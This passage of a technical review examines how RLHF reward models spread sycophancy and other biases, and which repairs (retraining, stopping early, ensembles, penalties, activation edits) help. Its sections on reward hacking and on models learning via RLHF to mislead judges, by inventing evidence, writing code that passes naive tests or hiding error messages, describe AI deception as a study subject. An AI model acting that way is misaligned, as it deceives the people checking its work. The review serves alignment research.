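The link also weakens when the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the judges' preferences, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues give a bound on the resulting gap. If every probability on mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90% and the fitted model misses by 2 percentage points on average, the tilt can fall short of the judges' average log-odds by up to 0.22. That could cancel most of a small bias or make a slightly positive one look negative.

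Judges may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a large part of the cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

### Does the tilt predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues tested this theory in two parts, using questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's doubtful suggestion or objection to questions from trivia and misconception datasets. The first part produced the finding that agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

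Three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, scored the agreeing and correcting answers. The share of prompts with a positive tilt was similar for all three, and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant's earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer.

In the second half, they sorted the prompts by the sign of the tilt and used a different policy, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. This policy wrote N answers to each prompt without instructions to agree or correct, and the reward model picked the best one. As N grew, the share of selected answers that were sycophantic rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the rest.

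This experiment is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test is easier to pass than it looks because the same reward model measured the tilt and chose the answers. If the two sets of answers are alike, the theorem nearly guarantees the result. Beyond the theorem, the experiment shows that a tilt measured on answers written to specification carries over to another policy's ordinary answers. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

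Shapira and colleagues also compared the Llama policy with a version trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic. This comparison is closer to what developers do, but it covers only one pair of models. They did not train a policy over several rounds, so a larger N has to serve as a proxy for more training.

### Where the argument fails

The first premise is false on most of the prompts in that test. When the tilt is negative, the same algebra shows flattery decreasing. With a 1-point penalty, it would fall from 20% to 8.4% and then 3.3%. The sign of the tilt can also depend on who supplied the comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined cases where a user makes an unfounded claim about morals or relationships. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models, people preferred the more validating answer more often, by a margin of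 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, the margin was −2.3 points.

However, when the tilt is positive on some prompts and negative on others, the overall rate of a bias can fall before it rises. Suppose that flattery starts at a rate of 20% on every prompt, and that it earns 1 point on 35% of prompts and loses 1 point on the other 65%, so the average tilt is negative. After one round at β = 1, the overall rate dips to 19.6%, and a developer watching the average would see nothing wrong. After two more rounds it is 30%, because flattery has nearly vanished from the prompts where it loses points and reached 83.4% on the others.

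The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real policy is one network that generalises across prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* raises the possibility that data full of valid claims could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favour agreement in general. If so, prompts with a negative tilt are less safe than the formula implies.

*SAGE* (2026) bounds how much one round can strengthen a feature the policy almost never shows. If a share p of the reference policy's answers earns any reward, and the reward is at most R, one round can shift at most (exp(βR) − 1) × p of the probability. For a feature that appears in one answer in a thousand and earns 1 point at β = 1, the shift is less than 0.2 percentage points.

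But the bound covers only one round. By the odds rule, the same feature reaches 0.27% after the first round, 13% after the fifth and 52% after the seventh. Rarity delays the increase, but only a feature with a probability of exactly zero never becomes more common, as Shu and colleagues note. In practice, a very rare feature may also escape reinforcement because training uses sampled answers. With eight answers per prompt, a one-in-a-thousand feature is absent from all eight on 99% of prompts.

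So something has to introduce the behaviour before a biased reward can spread it, and something other than RLHF can do this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open models at different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Base models gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

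The models first gave way to that objection at the supervised fine-tuning stage, before any preference training. DPO then made this less common in one family of models, Tülu 3, and more common in another, OLMo 2. This fits the view that preference training can strengthen or weaken a behaviour, though here the behaviour began before it. The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues looked only at which letter the models chose, so they could behave differently in longer answers.

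Rare extreme rewards cause a different kind of failure, because exp(β × r) grows so fast with r. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which such rewards reverse the direction of training. Suppose every flattering answer scores 1 and the others score 0, except for one in a hundred of them that scores 5. The tilt is 0.95 in favour of flattery, and a round at β = 0.5 raises flattery from 20% to 27%. The next three rounds lower it to 21.5%, 5.5% and 0.8%, as the few answers that scored 5 come to make up nearly all of the output.

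Those answers might be excellent corrections, or they might be a kind of text that the reward model badly overrates, in which case one bias has replaced another.

Extremely low scores matter much less than extremely high ones. The judges who choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs have a tilt of −0.09, so a very weak round would reduce agreement slightly. At β = 1, agreement instead rises from 20% to about 25%, because the terrible answers can lose no more than their own small share, while the many answers that win narrowly all gain share. The average tilt is therefore a reliable guide only when training is weak.

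Finally, real training does not reach the exact solution, because developers stop after a limited number of steps and the network may not be able to represent the best policy. Shu and colleagues treat these shortfalls as drift from the exact path, which can build up from round to round.

An experiment in *From Preference Data to Personalization* gives some idea of how far practice differs from theory. It trained Llama 3.2 3B against a language model that judged answers by a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one rubric emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. The researchers chose values likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, and some rubrics rewarded it explicitly. The one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong."

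The gap in inappropriate agreement between the two sets of models grew throughout training, from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The argument predicts this pattern for continued training against a fixed signal. With 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions.

The effect was small, however, perhaps because the rubrics created only a slight tilt or because 1,000 steps left the policy far from the optimum. The final rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. In terms of odds, this difference is roughly an eighth of the effect of one round in the flattery example. The gap was still widening when training stopped.

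## Does collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model help?

Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model between rounds on judges' comparisons of the current policy's answers, which gives judges a chance to correct the reward model's errors. If the old reward model overrated some kind of answer, the policy now writes many answers of that kind, so judges see them and can mark them down.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made the original case at Anthropic for collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model. Their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to the early comparisons containing too few answers good enough to score that high. So they had their best policy write new answers, asked crowd-workers to compare them, mixed these comparisons with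 the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the combined data.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports a controlled experiment on whether collecting new feedback helps. It compared two 52-billion-parameter policies whose reward models had each learned from about 44,000 comparisons. For one policy, all the comparisons were of early models' answers. For the other, only a third involved early models, and the rest came from best-of-N sampling and from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowd-workers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data, so the choice of answers to compare made a difference even with the amount of data held fixed.

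But crowd-workers also supplied the comparisons in this test, so if they favored flattery, a policy that had learned to flatter them would have done well. This is a real concern because the same project produced hh-rlhf, the dataset in which Sharma and colleagues later found that matching the user's views made an answer more likely to be preferred.

New comparisons also get harder to judge as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with the crd-workers on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers, but only 67% of those between answers from RLHF policies. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes the same trend across 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons. The share of pairs that annotators rated nearly equal, or could not decide between, rose sharply.

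This can make a small bias more important. Suppose judges in effect give agreement with the user a bonus of 0.24 points. If a correction is really 2 points better than an agreeing reply, they choose the correction 85% of the time instead of 88%, which is a small difference. If it is only 0.2 points better, they choose it 49% of the time instead of 55%, so they now pick the worse reply more often than the better one.

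### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Wolf and colleagues ran the first systematic study of overoptimisation in iterated RLHF. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy with reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps.

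In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed and turned negative once its KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original kept a positive score at that distance. The gap between the trained reward model's scores and the gold model's also narrowed. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version Wolf and colleagues tried.

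Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training the reward model on only the latest batch, or on a mixed sample of the same size, helped less. This may simply be because pooling provided more data, since by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did not work as well as pooling, at least with the smaller reward models.

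Results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the original fine-tuned policy was most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, a policy that had overoptimised early did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had also made its answers less varied, which left later rounds little to select from. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

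A better reward model does not by itself fix a policy already trained against a worse one, which is consistent with the arithmetic of repeated rounds.

The study's main limit is that the same gold model labelled the comparisons and graded the final policies. If it had overrated flattery, the new reward models would have learned to do the same from its labels, and the resulting flattery would have raised the policies' grades. The experiment therefore tests whether retraining helps a reward model learn the gold model's preferences, but it can't show what happens when those preferences are wrong.

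### Retraining against known exploits

Even with a good judge, it is not clear that retraining would ever eliminate the reward model's errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied this with a much larger policy, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote a counsellor's replies to patients. The reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. Over 200 training steps the reward kept rising, while the policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay", which is harmless in one reply but sounds scripted in most of them, grew from almost none to about 60%.

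In a separate run, a language model had monitored the training and listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to favour. Baldo and colleagues used this list to create about 15,000 new comparisons. Each comparison paired a high-scoring reply that had none of the habits with a reply to the same prompt that had at least one, and marked the first as better. They then retrained the reward model on these and the roughly 30,000 original comparisons.

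The new reward model failed in the same way. The benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The habits were mostly different this time, which suggests that retraining removed many of the old exploits and that optimisation then produced others. The usual check on a reward model, agreement with held-out preferences, would not have revealed any of this, because the old and new versions scored almost the same (78.5% and 78.6%).

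However, this was not quite a test of fresh feedback, because a rule, rather than psychologists, picked the winner of each new pair. The rule relied partly on the old reward model's scores to ensure that the winners were good, so some of the old model's biases may have carried over. The test also involved only one retraining, in one field. New judgments from psychologists, collected over several rounds, might have worked better.

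Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that retraining can even reinforce a reward model's errors. They reason that the policy determines which answers the next reward model learns from, but ordinary RLHF ignores this influence. They demonstrate the problem in a simulation where each "answer" is a point in a ten-dimensional space and its true quality is known. The reward model is a small neural network that learns from a running store of 50 recent answers. Under ordinary iterated training, the policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away from it.

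The failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality, and a larger network often did much better. This makes sense because a model that is too simple will misjudge some responses whatever data it is trained on, and new data may only change which responses it misjudges.

As a remedy, Gauthier and colleagues adjust each answer's reward according to how retraining is likely to change it. If the reward model gives an answer r and its true value is U, the adjustment is proportional to

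−(r − U) × (sensitivity of r to retraining)

An overrated answer therefore loses some of its reward before the reward model has learned to score it correctly. Nobody knows U for real answers, so a practical version estimates the error from how the score changed between the last two reward models. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, this version won 242 comparisons against ordinary iterated RLHF and lost 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated judge when choosing answers won 440 and lost 256, but it had information that the ordinary method lacked. The experiment also retrained only the last layer of the reward model, a kind of restriction that makes problems more likely.

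Developers of deployed systems don't seem to rely on fresh comparisons alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, the team trained reward models on newly gathered data. They also filtered the comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length and emoji count, so that the reward model would not mistake these for quality, and asked annotators to flag replies that repeated a template.

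Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on users after launch increased engagement, so the process clearly can keep improving a model on the measure its developers care about. But people may well engage more with a model that flatters them, so the result is weak evidence about whether biases of that kind went down.

### Good answers that share an irrelevant trait

A reward model can learn a bias even when judges label every comparison correctly. For example, a policy's good answers might nearly always mention artificial intelligence, whatever the question, while its bad answers seldom do. Judges choose the good answers because they are good, but the labels record only which answer won, so a reward model trained on them may come to reward the mention as well.

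Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, planted such a link in a 7-billion-parameter model and then trained it with RLHF. The share of its answers containing the keyword "AI" rose from 19.4% to close to 100% after training with PPO or DPO. Best-of-N selection had a weaker effect, raising the share from 20% with one sample to 60% with 16.

When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, GPT-4.1, preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. Overall, however, the keyword was more common in the answers it preferred, and data from human judges had the same imbalance. In a survey covering 993 prompts, the keyword appeared only in the answer that people thought best in 36% of cases, and only in the one they thought worst in 1.3%. The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices scored the version with the keyword higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs.

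Replacing that reward model with an independent one did not stop the trait from spreading. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, and the trait became more common under best-of-N selection with each of them, even though all four scored an answer lower, on average, for mentioning AI when the content was otherwise similar. One of the four, URM, scored answers with the keyword about 1.6 points lower in similar pairs. But among the answers the policy wrote, those with the keyword scored 6.5 points higher on average, because they were much better in other ways. The reward tilt was therefore positive even though URM had no bias in favor of the keyword.

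The effect was smaller in the reverse case, where Hahm and colleagues took two clean models, whose good answers were not linked to the keyword, and trained them against reward models that had learned from the tainted comparisons. The share of answers with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A biased reward model was therefore enough to spread the trait, but was much less effective than a policy whose good answers already had it. When the researchers made the original link weak, best-of-16 still raised the share of answers with the trait from 11% to 33%, but when they made the link negligible, the trait did not spread.

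They then tried iterated RLHF, following the recipe that had worked well for Wolf and colleagues. In each round, they added comparisons of answers from the best policy so far to the old comparisons, retrained the reward model on all of them, and restarted policy training from the initial policy. The trait spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then, the policy's answers were also improving more slowly.

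The makeup of the data helps explain the delay:

| Which answers in the pair contain the keyword | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred one | 41.21% | 22.48% | 16.88% |
| Both | 3.12% | 49.69% | 64.52% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 27.77% | 18.56% |
| Only the rejected one | 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

Judges never came to reject the trait. Even in the fifth round's data, an answer with the keyword beat one without it more than 99% of the time. But most pairs now had the keyword in both answers, so they could no longer train the reward model to favour it. A good answer without the keyword beating a poor one with it would have broken the link most directly. Such comparisons almost never occurred because the policy seldom wrote the answers they required, so collecting more of its answers is a slow way to find them.

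Three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features did not solve the problem either. The trait reached 100% with one of them, WARM. InfoRM and RRM held it to at most 59% and 67%, but their policies beat the starting model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons, compared with more than 90% for WARM's.

Because the link was planted, these results show how RLHF affects such a link but don't measure how often one exists. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. The counsellor's "Okay" might be a natural example of an irrelevant trait that happened to accompany good answers, but Baldo and colleagues did not test for that, and the reward model may just have scored the word itself highly.

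### Judges who cannot see the fault

In other cases the judges get the comparison wrong, and training may make this more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a model's work before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run their own tests on. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, so the judges had a reason to be careful.

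RLHF raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely changed. On questions about passages that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted the wrong answer 41% of the time before and 65% after. The reward model in this case had learned from human verdicts on the same kind of task. For programs, the rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 18 points. The trained model quoted selectively or invented evidence for its wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to try.

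Wen and colleagues did not retrain the reward model, but their result suggests what could happen if someone did. Taking the majority view of several judges normally improves labels. If five independent judges each have a 41% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority accepts it 33% of the time. If each has a 65% chance, as after RLHF, a majority accepts it 76% of the time, so extra judges with the same three minutes would make the labels worse. Judges with more time or better tools might do better, but the policies in this study were small by today's standards, and today's models write answers that are harder to check.

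In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result about judges who see only part of what a model did. In one example, an agent can try to install software, and the judge sees only the log. The installation sometimes fails, and the agent can show or hide the error message. When the log contains nothing about the installation, the judge can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted it.

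Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because it also misleads the user, and making no attempt is worth 0. If the judge thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means no attempt was made, the judge will value it at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. That is 4.4 points higher than the visible error, even though a hidden failure is 1 point worse. The judge would have to be at least 83% sure that the silent log hid a failure before preferring the visible error.

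In general, a run's apparent value is the average true value of all the runs that could have produced what the judge saw, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns this apparent value. Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy is best by apparent value but not by true value, it must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly best policy that RLHF would pass over:

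- Deceptive inflation: it looks better to the judge and leads the judge to overestimate its work by more on average.
- Overjustification: it reduces how much the judge underestimates its work, but does worse work overall, as when an agent fills the log with details that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the job.

The theorem assumes that the agent's actions fully determine what the judge sees, and that the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to apparent value. Real judges are less consistent than this, which probably doesn't help.

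Since the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons, another batch from the same judges would change nothing, but changing what the judges believe could help. Lang and colleagues note that if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would match on average. Nobody has such a judge, but developers could tell their annotators between rounds that a log with no error messages often means a hidden failure. The new labels would then contain information that the old ones lacked.

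When training the reward model, developers could also try to correct for what judges can't see. This sometimes fails even if they know exactly what the judges believe. For example, if a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, the judges' comparisons depend only on the average value of the two cases, and no amount of data can determine the value of each. In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, the correction led to the right behaviour in three, once by luck.

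### Which errors retraining corrects and which it copies

Retraining works best when the reward model errs on unfamiliar answers that the judges would have compared correctly. Wolf and colleagues' results support this, while Baldo and colleagues' suggest that correcting one set of errors can expose another. A bias inherited from the base model should also fade, though slowly, as Christian and colleagues found. But developers often build each new reward model from the same base, as Wolf and colleagues did, so the bias returns at the start of every round, which is another reason to keep the old comparisons.

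Retraining the reward model on new feedback reproduces the errors that judges share. If the judges favour flattery, each new reward model will too. When each round starts from the previous round's policy, flattery grows just as it would have without retraining.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove a related result for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Repeated rounds can push nearly all of the policy's output towards the top-ranked kind of answer if judges rank answers consistently, but the policy may never settle if their preferences are circular. Suppose judges prefer warm answers to brief ones, brief to detailed, and detailed to warm, by 70 to 30 each time. When 80% of the policy's answers are warm and the rest are evenly split, a detailed answer beats a randomly chosen one 64% of the time, so the next round favours detail.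 Once detailed answers dominate, brief ones start to win. This cycling happens when updates are strong and the comparisons come mostly from the current policy. Chen and colleagues also identify gentler settings that guarantee stability.

Evidence about shared errors in real assistants is older and less direct. An appendix to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tracks a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which Perez and colleagues had studied in 2022, through reinforcement learning. The assistant increasingly adjusted its feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it, and its answers to match the user's beliefs. There was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistakes. The assistant was trained against only one reward model, so the experiment doesn't test retraining. But that reward model was trained partly on hh-rlhf, and a successor trained on more comparisons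 from judges with the same leaning would have learned the same bias. To remove such a bias, developers have to change who judges the answers, what the judges can see, or how the reward uses their choices.

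## Which repairs work on the reward signal itself?

Developers who can't get better judgments can still change how training uses the ones they have. They can strengthen the KL penalty, stop training earlier, or average several reward models without knowing what the reward model gets wrong. They can also target a known bias, such as a preference for flattery or length. The general repairs limit the harm from a bias, but the reward still encourages it. A targeted repair can reverse that incentive if it corrects for the right bias.

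### Stopping sooner

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation goes on. The researchers used labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to train reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each one and compared its gold score with d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The scores followed two simple curves:

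- Best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). It returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance with best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the scores up to N = 60,000.

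Stopping at the peak clearly helps, if one can find it. The KL penalty turned out to do much the same thing. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty made the policy settle earlier but did not make it any better at a given distance. (Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.)

The flattery example shows why neither method changes the direction of training. One round at β = 1 raises flattery from 20% to 40.5%. Halving β to 0.5 raises it only to 29%, but any positive β still increases flattery because it multiplies the odds by more than 1. Halving β also weakens training on whatever the reward model gets right, so a feature that fully deserves its 1-point bonus would also reach only 29%.

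How far it is safe to optimise depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among answers, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation has nothing left to gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The predicted shape fitted well when Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But those labels were correct apart from some random noise, so the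 rule covers errors that come from having too little data. It gives no safe distance for a bias that the judges share.

### A perfect reward with a biased starting point

The KL penalty can also preserve a bias that the reward model doesn't have. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly. When the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the trained policy's odds of giving one answer over another equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer the first.

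Suppose people prefer a correction to an agreeing reply by 60 to 40, but the reference policy agrees 80% of the time. Training multiplies its odds of agreeing, which are 4 to 1, by 40/60. The new odds are 2.67 to 1, so the trained policy still agrees 73% of the time. The same problem remains with other common measures of distance from the reference policy, and stopping training early only changes how close the policy gets to a biased target.

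Xiao and colleagues want a policy to give each answer as often as people prefer it. This standard suits matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, but not the question about muscle, where the policy should never give a wrong answer. Their method replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the ideal policy matches the reward model's preferences whatever the starting point. A practical version still uses the reference policy to screen out gibberish. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on one language model and 41% on another, but in one setting it also raised the average answer length from 131 tokens to more than 200. A policy that matches its reward model exactly will also reproduce any bias toward flattery in that model.

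### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, their average score should be harder to exploit than the score of any one model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each copy for each task.

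The 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed under optimisation. Two reward models built on different copies chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models built on the same copy shared more of their errors, so averaging across copies worked better. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, best-of-N selection with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same data. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five from the same copy and to 90% with five from different copies. A separate language model also rated the ensembles' results higher.

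Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces their independent errors but not the biases they share. If each of five models has an independent error of typical size 1, averaging reduces it to about 0.45. But if all five give flattery a 1-point bonus, so does the average. Taking the lowest of the five scores is more cautious, but if the bonuses range from 0.6 to 1.4 points, flattery still gains 0.6 points.

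Eisenstein and colleagues found several such shared errors. When they trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Since the data did not favour lists, the reward models had probably all extrapolated in the same way to answers unlike those they had learned from. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong. WARM, one of the three robust designs that Hahm and colleagues tested, averages the weights of several reward models, and it also failed to stop their planted keyword.

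### Subtracting a penalty for the trait

A developer who knows which trait to look for can subtract points for it from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman trained a classifier to detect sycophancy, using about 400 labelled examples. They added questions with known answers, where agreeing with a correct user counts as good behaviour, because a classifier trained only on matters of opinion would penalise any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round.

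They scaled the penalty so that, across answers to the same prompt, it varied three quarters as much as the reward. To test it, they asked a language model to comment on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and measured how closely the tone of the comments followed the user's opinion. With UltraRM, an open reward model, best-of-N selection made the tone follow the user's opinion more closely as N rose to 32, but less closely with the penalty. A second reward model, Starling-RM, already discouraged this kind of flattery, and the penalty discouraged it further.

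So the penalty reversed the direction of the push for UltraRM. But Papadatos and Freedman used the corrected reward to select among existing answers, not to train a model, and they left the effect on quality to future work. Commenting on poems is also an easy test, because it doesn't show whether the corrected reward also penalises agreeing with users who are right.

The size of the penalty matters as well. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest one that works. Among all policies that agree with a mistaken user no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Training reaches that policy if agreeing answers lose

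λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

points, where m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the reference policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

In the flattery example at β = 1, every flattering answer scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, so m₁ is e, m₀ is 1, and λ is 1, which cancels the bonus. Now suppose half the flattering answers score 2 and half score 0, while non-flattering answers score 0 as before. The tilt is still 1 point, but m₁ is (e² + 1)/2, or 4.19, and λ is 1.43. Subtracting only the tilt would let flattery rise from 20% to 28%, because the flattering answers that score 2 would gain more than those that score 0 would lose.

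The correction subtracts the same amount from the reward of every answer that agrees with the user, so it doesn't change how the reward model ranks agreeing answers against each other, or disagreeing ones. For example, an answer that points out the user's mistake clearly still scores higher than one that rambles. The correction is minimal in this sense, which is a good reason to prefer it to a cruder penalty.

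The correction must also be updated as the policy changes. After one corrected round in the example above, 88% of the flattering answers are of the kind that scores 2. The next round needs a correction of 1.89 if it takes the new policy as its reference. If the developers kept subtracting 1.43, flattery would rise to 28% in that round. The correction also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so it doesn't reduce the sycophancy a policy already has.

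Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong, because a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The single penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate on individual prompts may still rise. They have not tested either version in training.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

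Fein and colleagues make their repair inside the reward model. They take its final-layer activations for examples with a trait, such as long correct solutions, and for matching examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. For every new answer with activation h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

h_new = h − (p · h) p

If the output layer is linear with weights w, removing the component of the hidden state h along the trait's unit direction p changes the reward by −(p · h)(w · p). This also corrects for the trait, but the size and sign of the correction depend on how the reward model was using that direction. The same procedure can therefore repair both an old reward model that favours long answers and a newer one that penalises them.

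The repair worked well for length. In the old OpenAssistant model, the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In best-of-64 selection on school mathematics, average accuracy across the five reward models rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The repair also reduced the penalty for hedged answers in all five models. Each model then tended to prefer a flat statement on questions it could answer and a hedged one on questions it got wrong, as it should. Bias towards answers in a particular position shrank in three of the five models.

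Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to no lower than 69.3%, even with several repairs at once. But removing too much of a direction can destroy useful information, as a test of stated confidence shows. The table gives the correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured and whether the model could answer the question. A higher correlation is better, and a strength of 1 removes the direction completely.

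| Reward model (base) | No repair | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The full repair more than doubled the correlation for the two Qwen-based models and cut it by more than half for the two Llama-based ones. A developer would have to tune the repair's strength for each reward model, which requires labelled data.

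Fein and colleagues could not repair sycophancy this way. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had some other drawback. The reward model seems to represent "the user suggested this" and "this is right" in overlapping ways. Fein and colleagues argue that a preference for one language model's style is also too entangled with content for a single direction to capture. These findings make Papadatos and Freedman's result look less general, but they don't contradict it, because that paper's main test had no right answers and so could not show whether a penalty reduces agreement with them.

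### Retraining on pairs with the trait added

Another approach is to train the reward model not to reward a trait for its own sake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five traits in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first had a language model rewrite answers to add one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared reward models' choices with the majority view of three people. On these pairs, having more of a trait had, on average, a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a moderate positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

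To repair the reward model, they took comparisons in which neither answer had the trait, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. In the new pairs, a good answer without the trait beats a poor answer with it. Hahm and colleagues' repeated rounds almost never produced such comparisons, and writing them deliberately is much quicker than waiting for them to turn up in further rounds.

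After fine-tuning on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases overall, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Average scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

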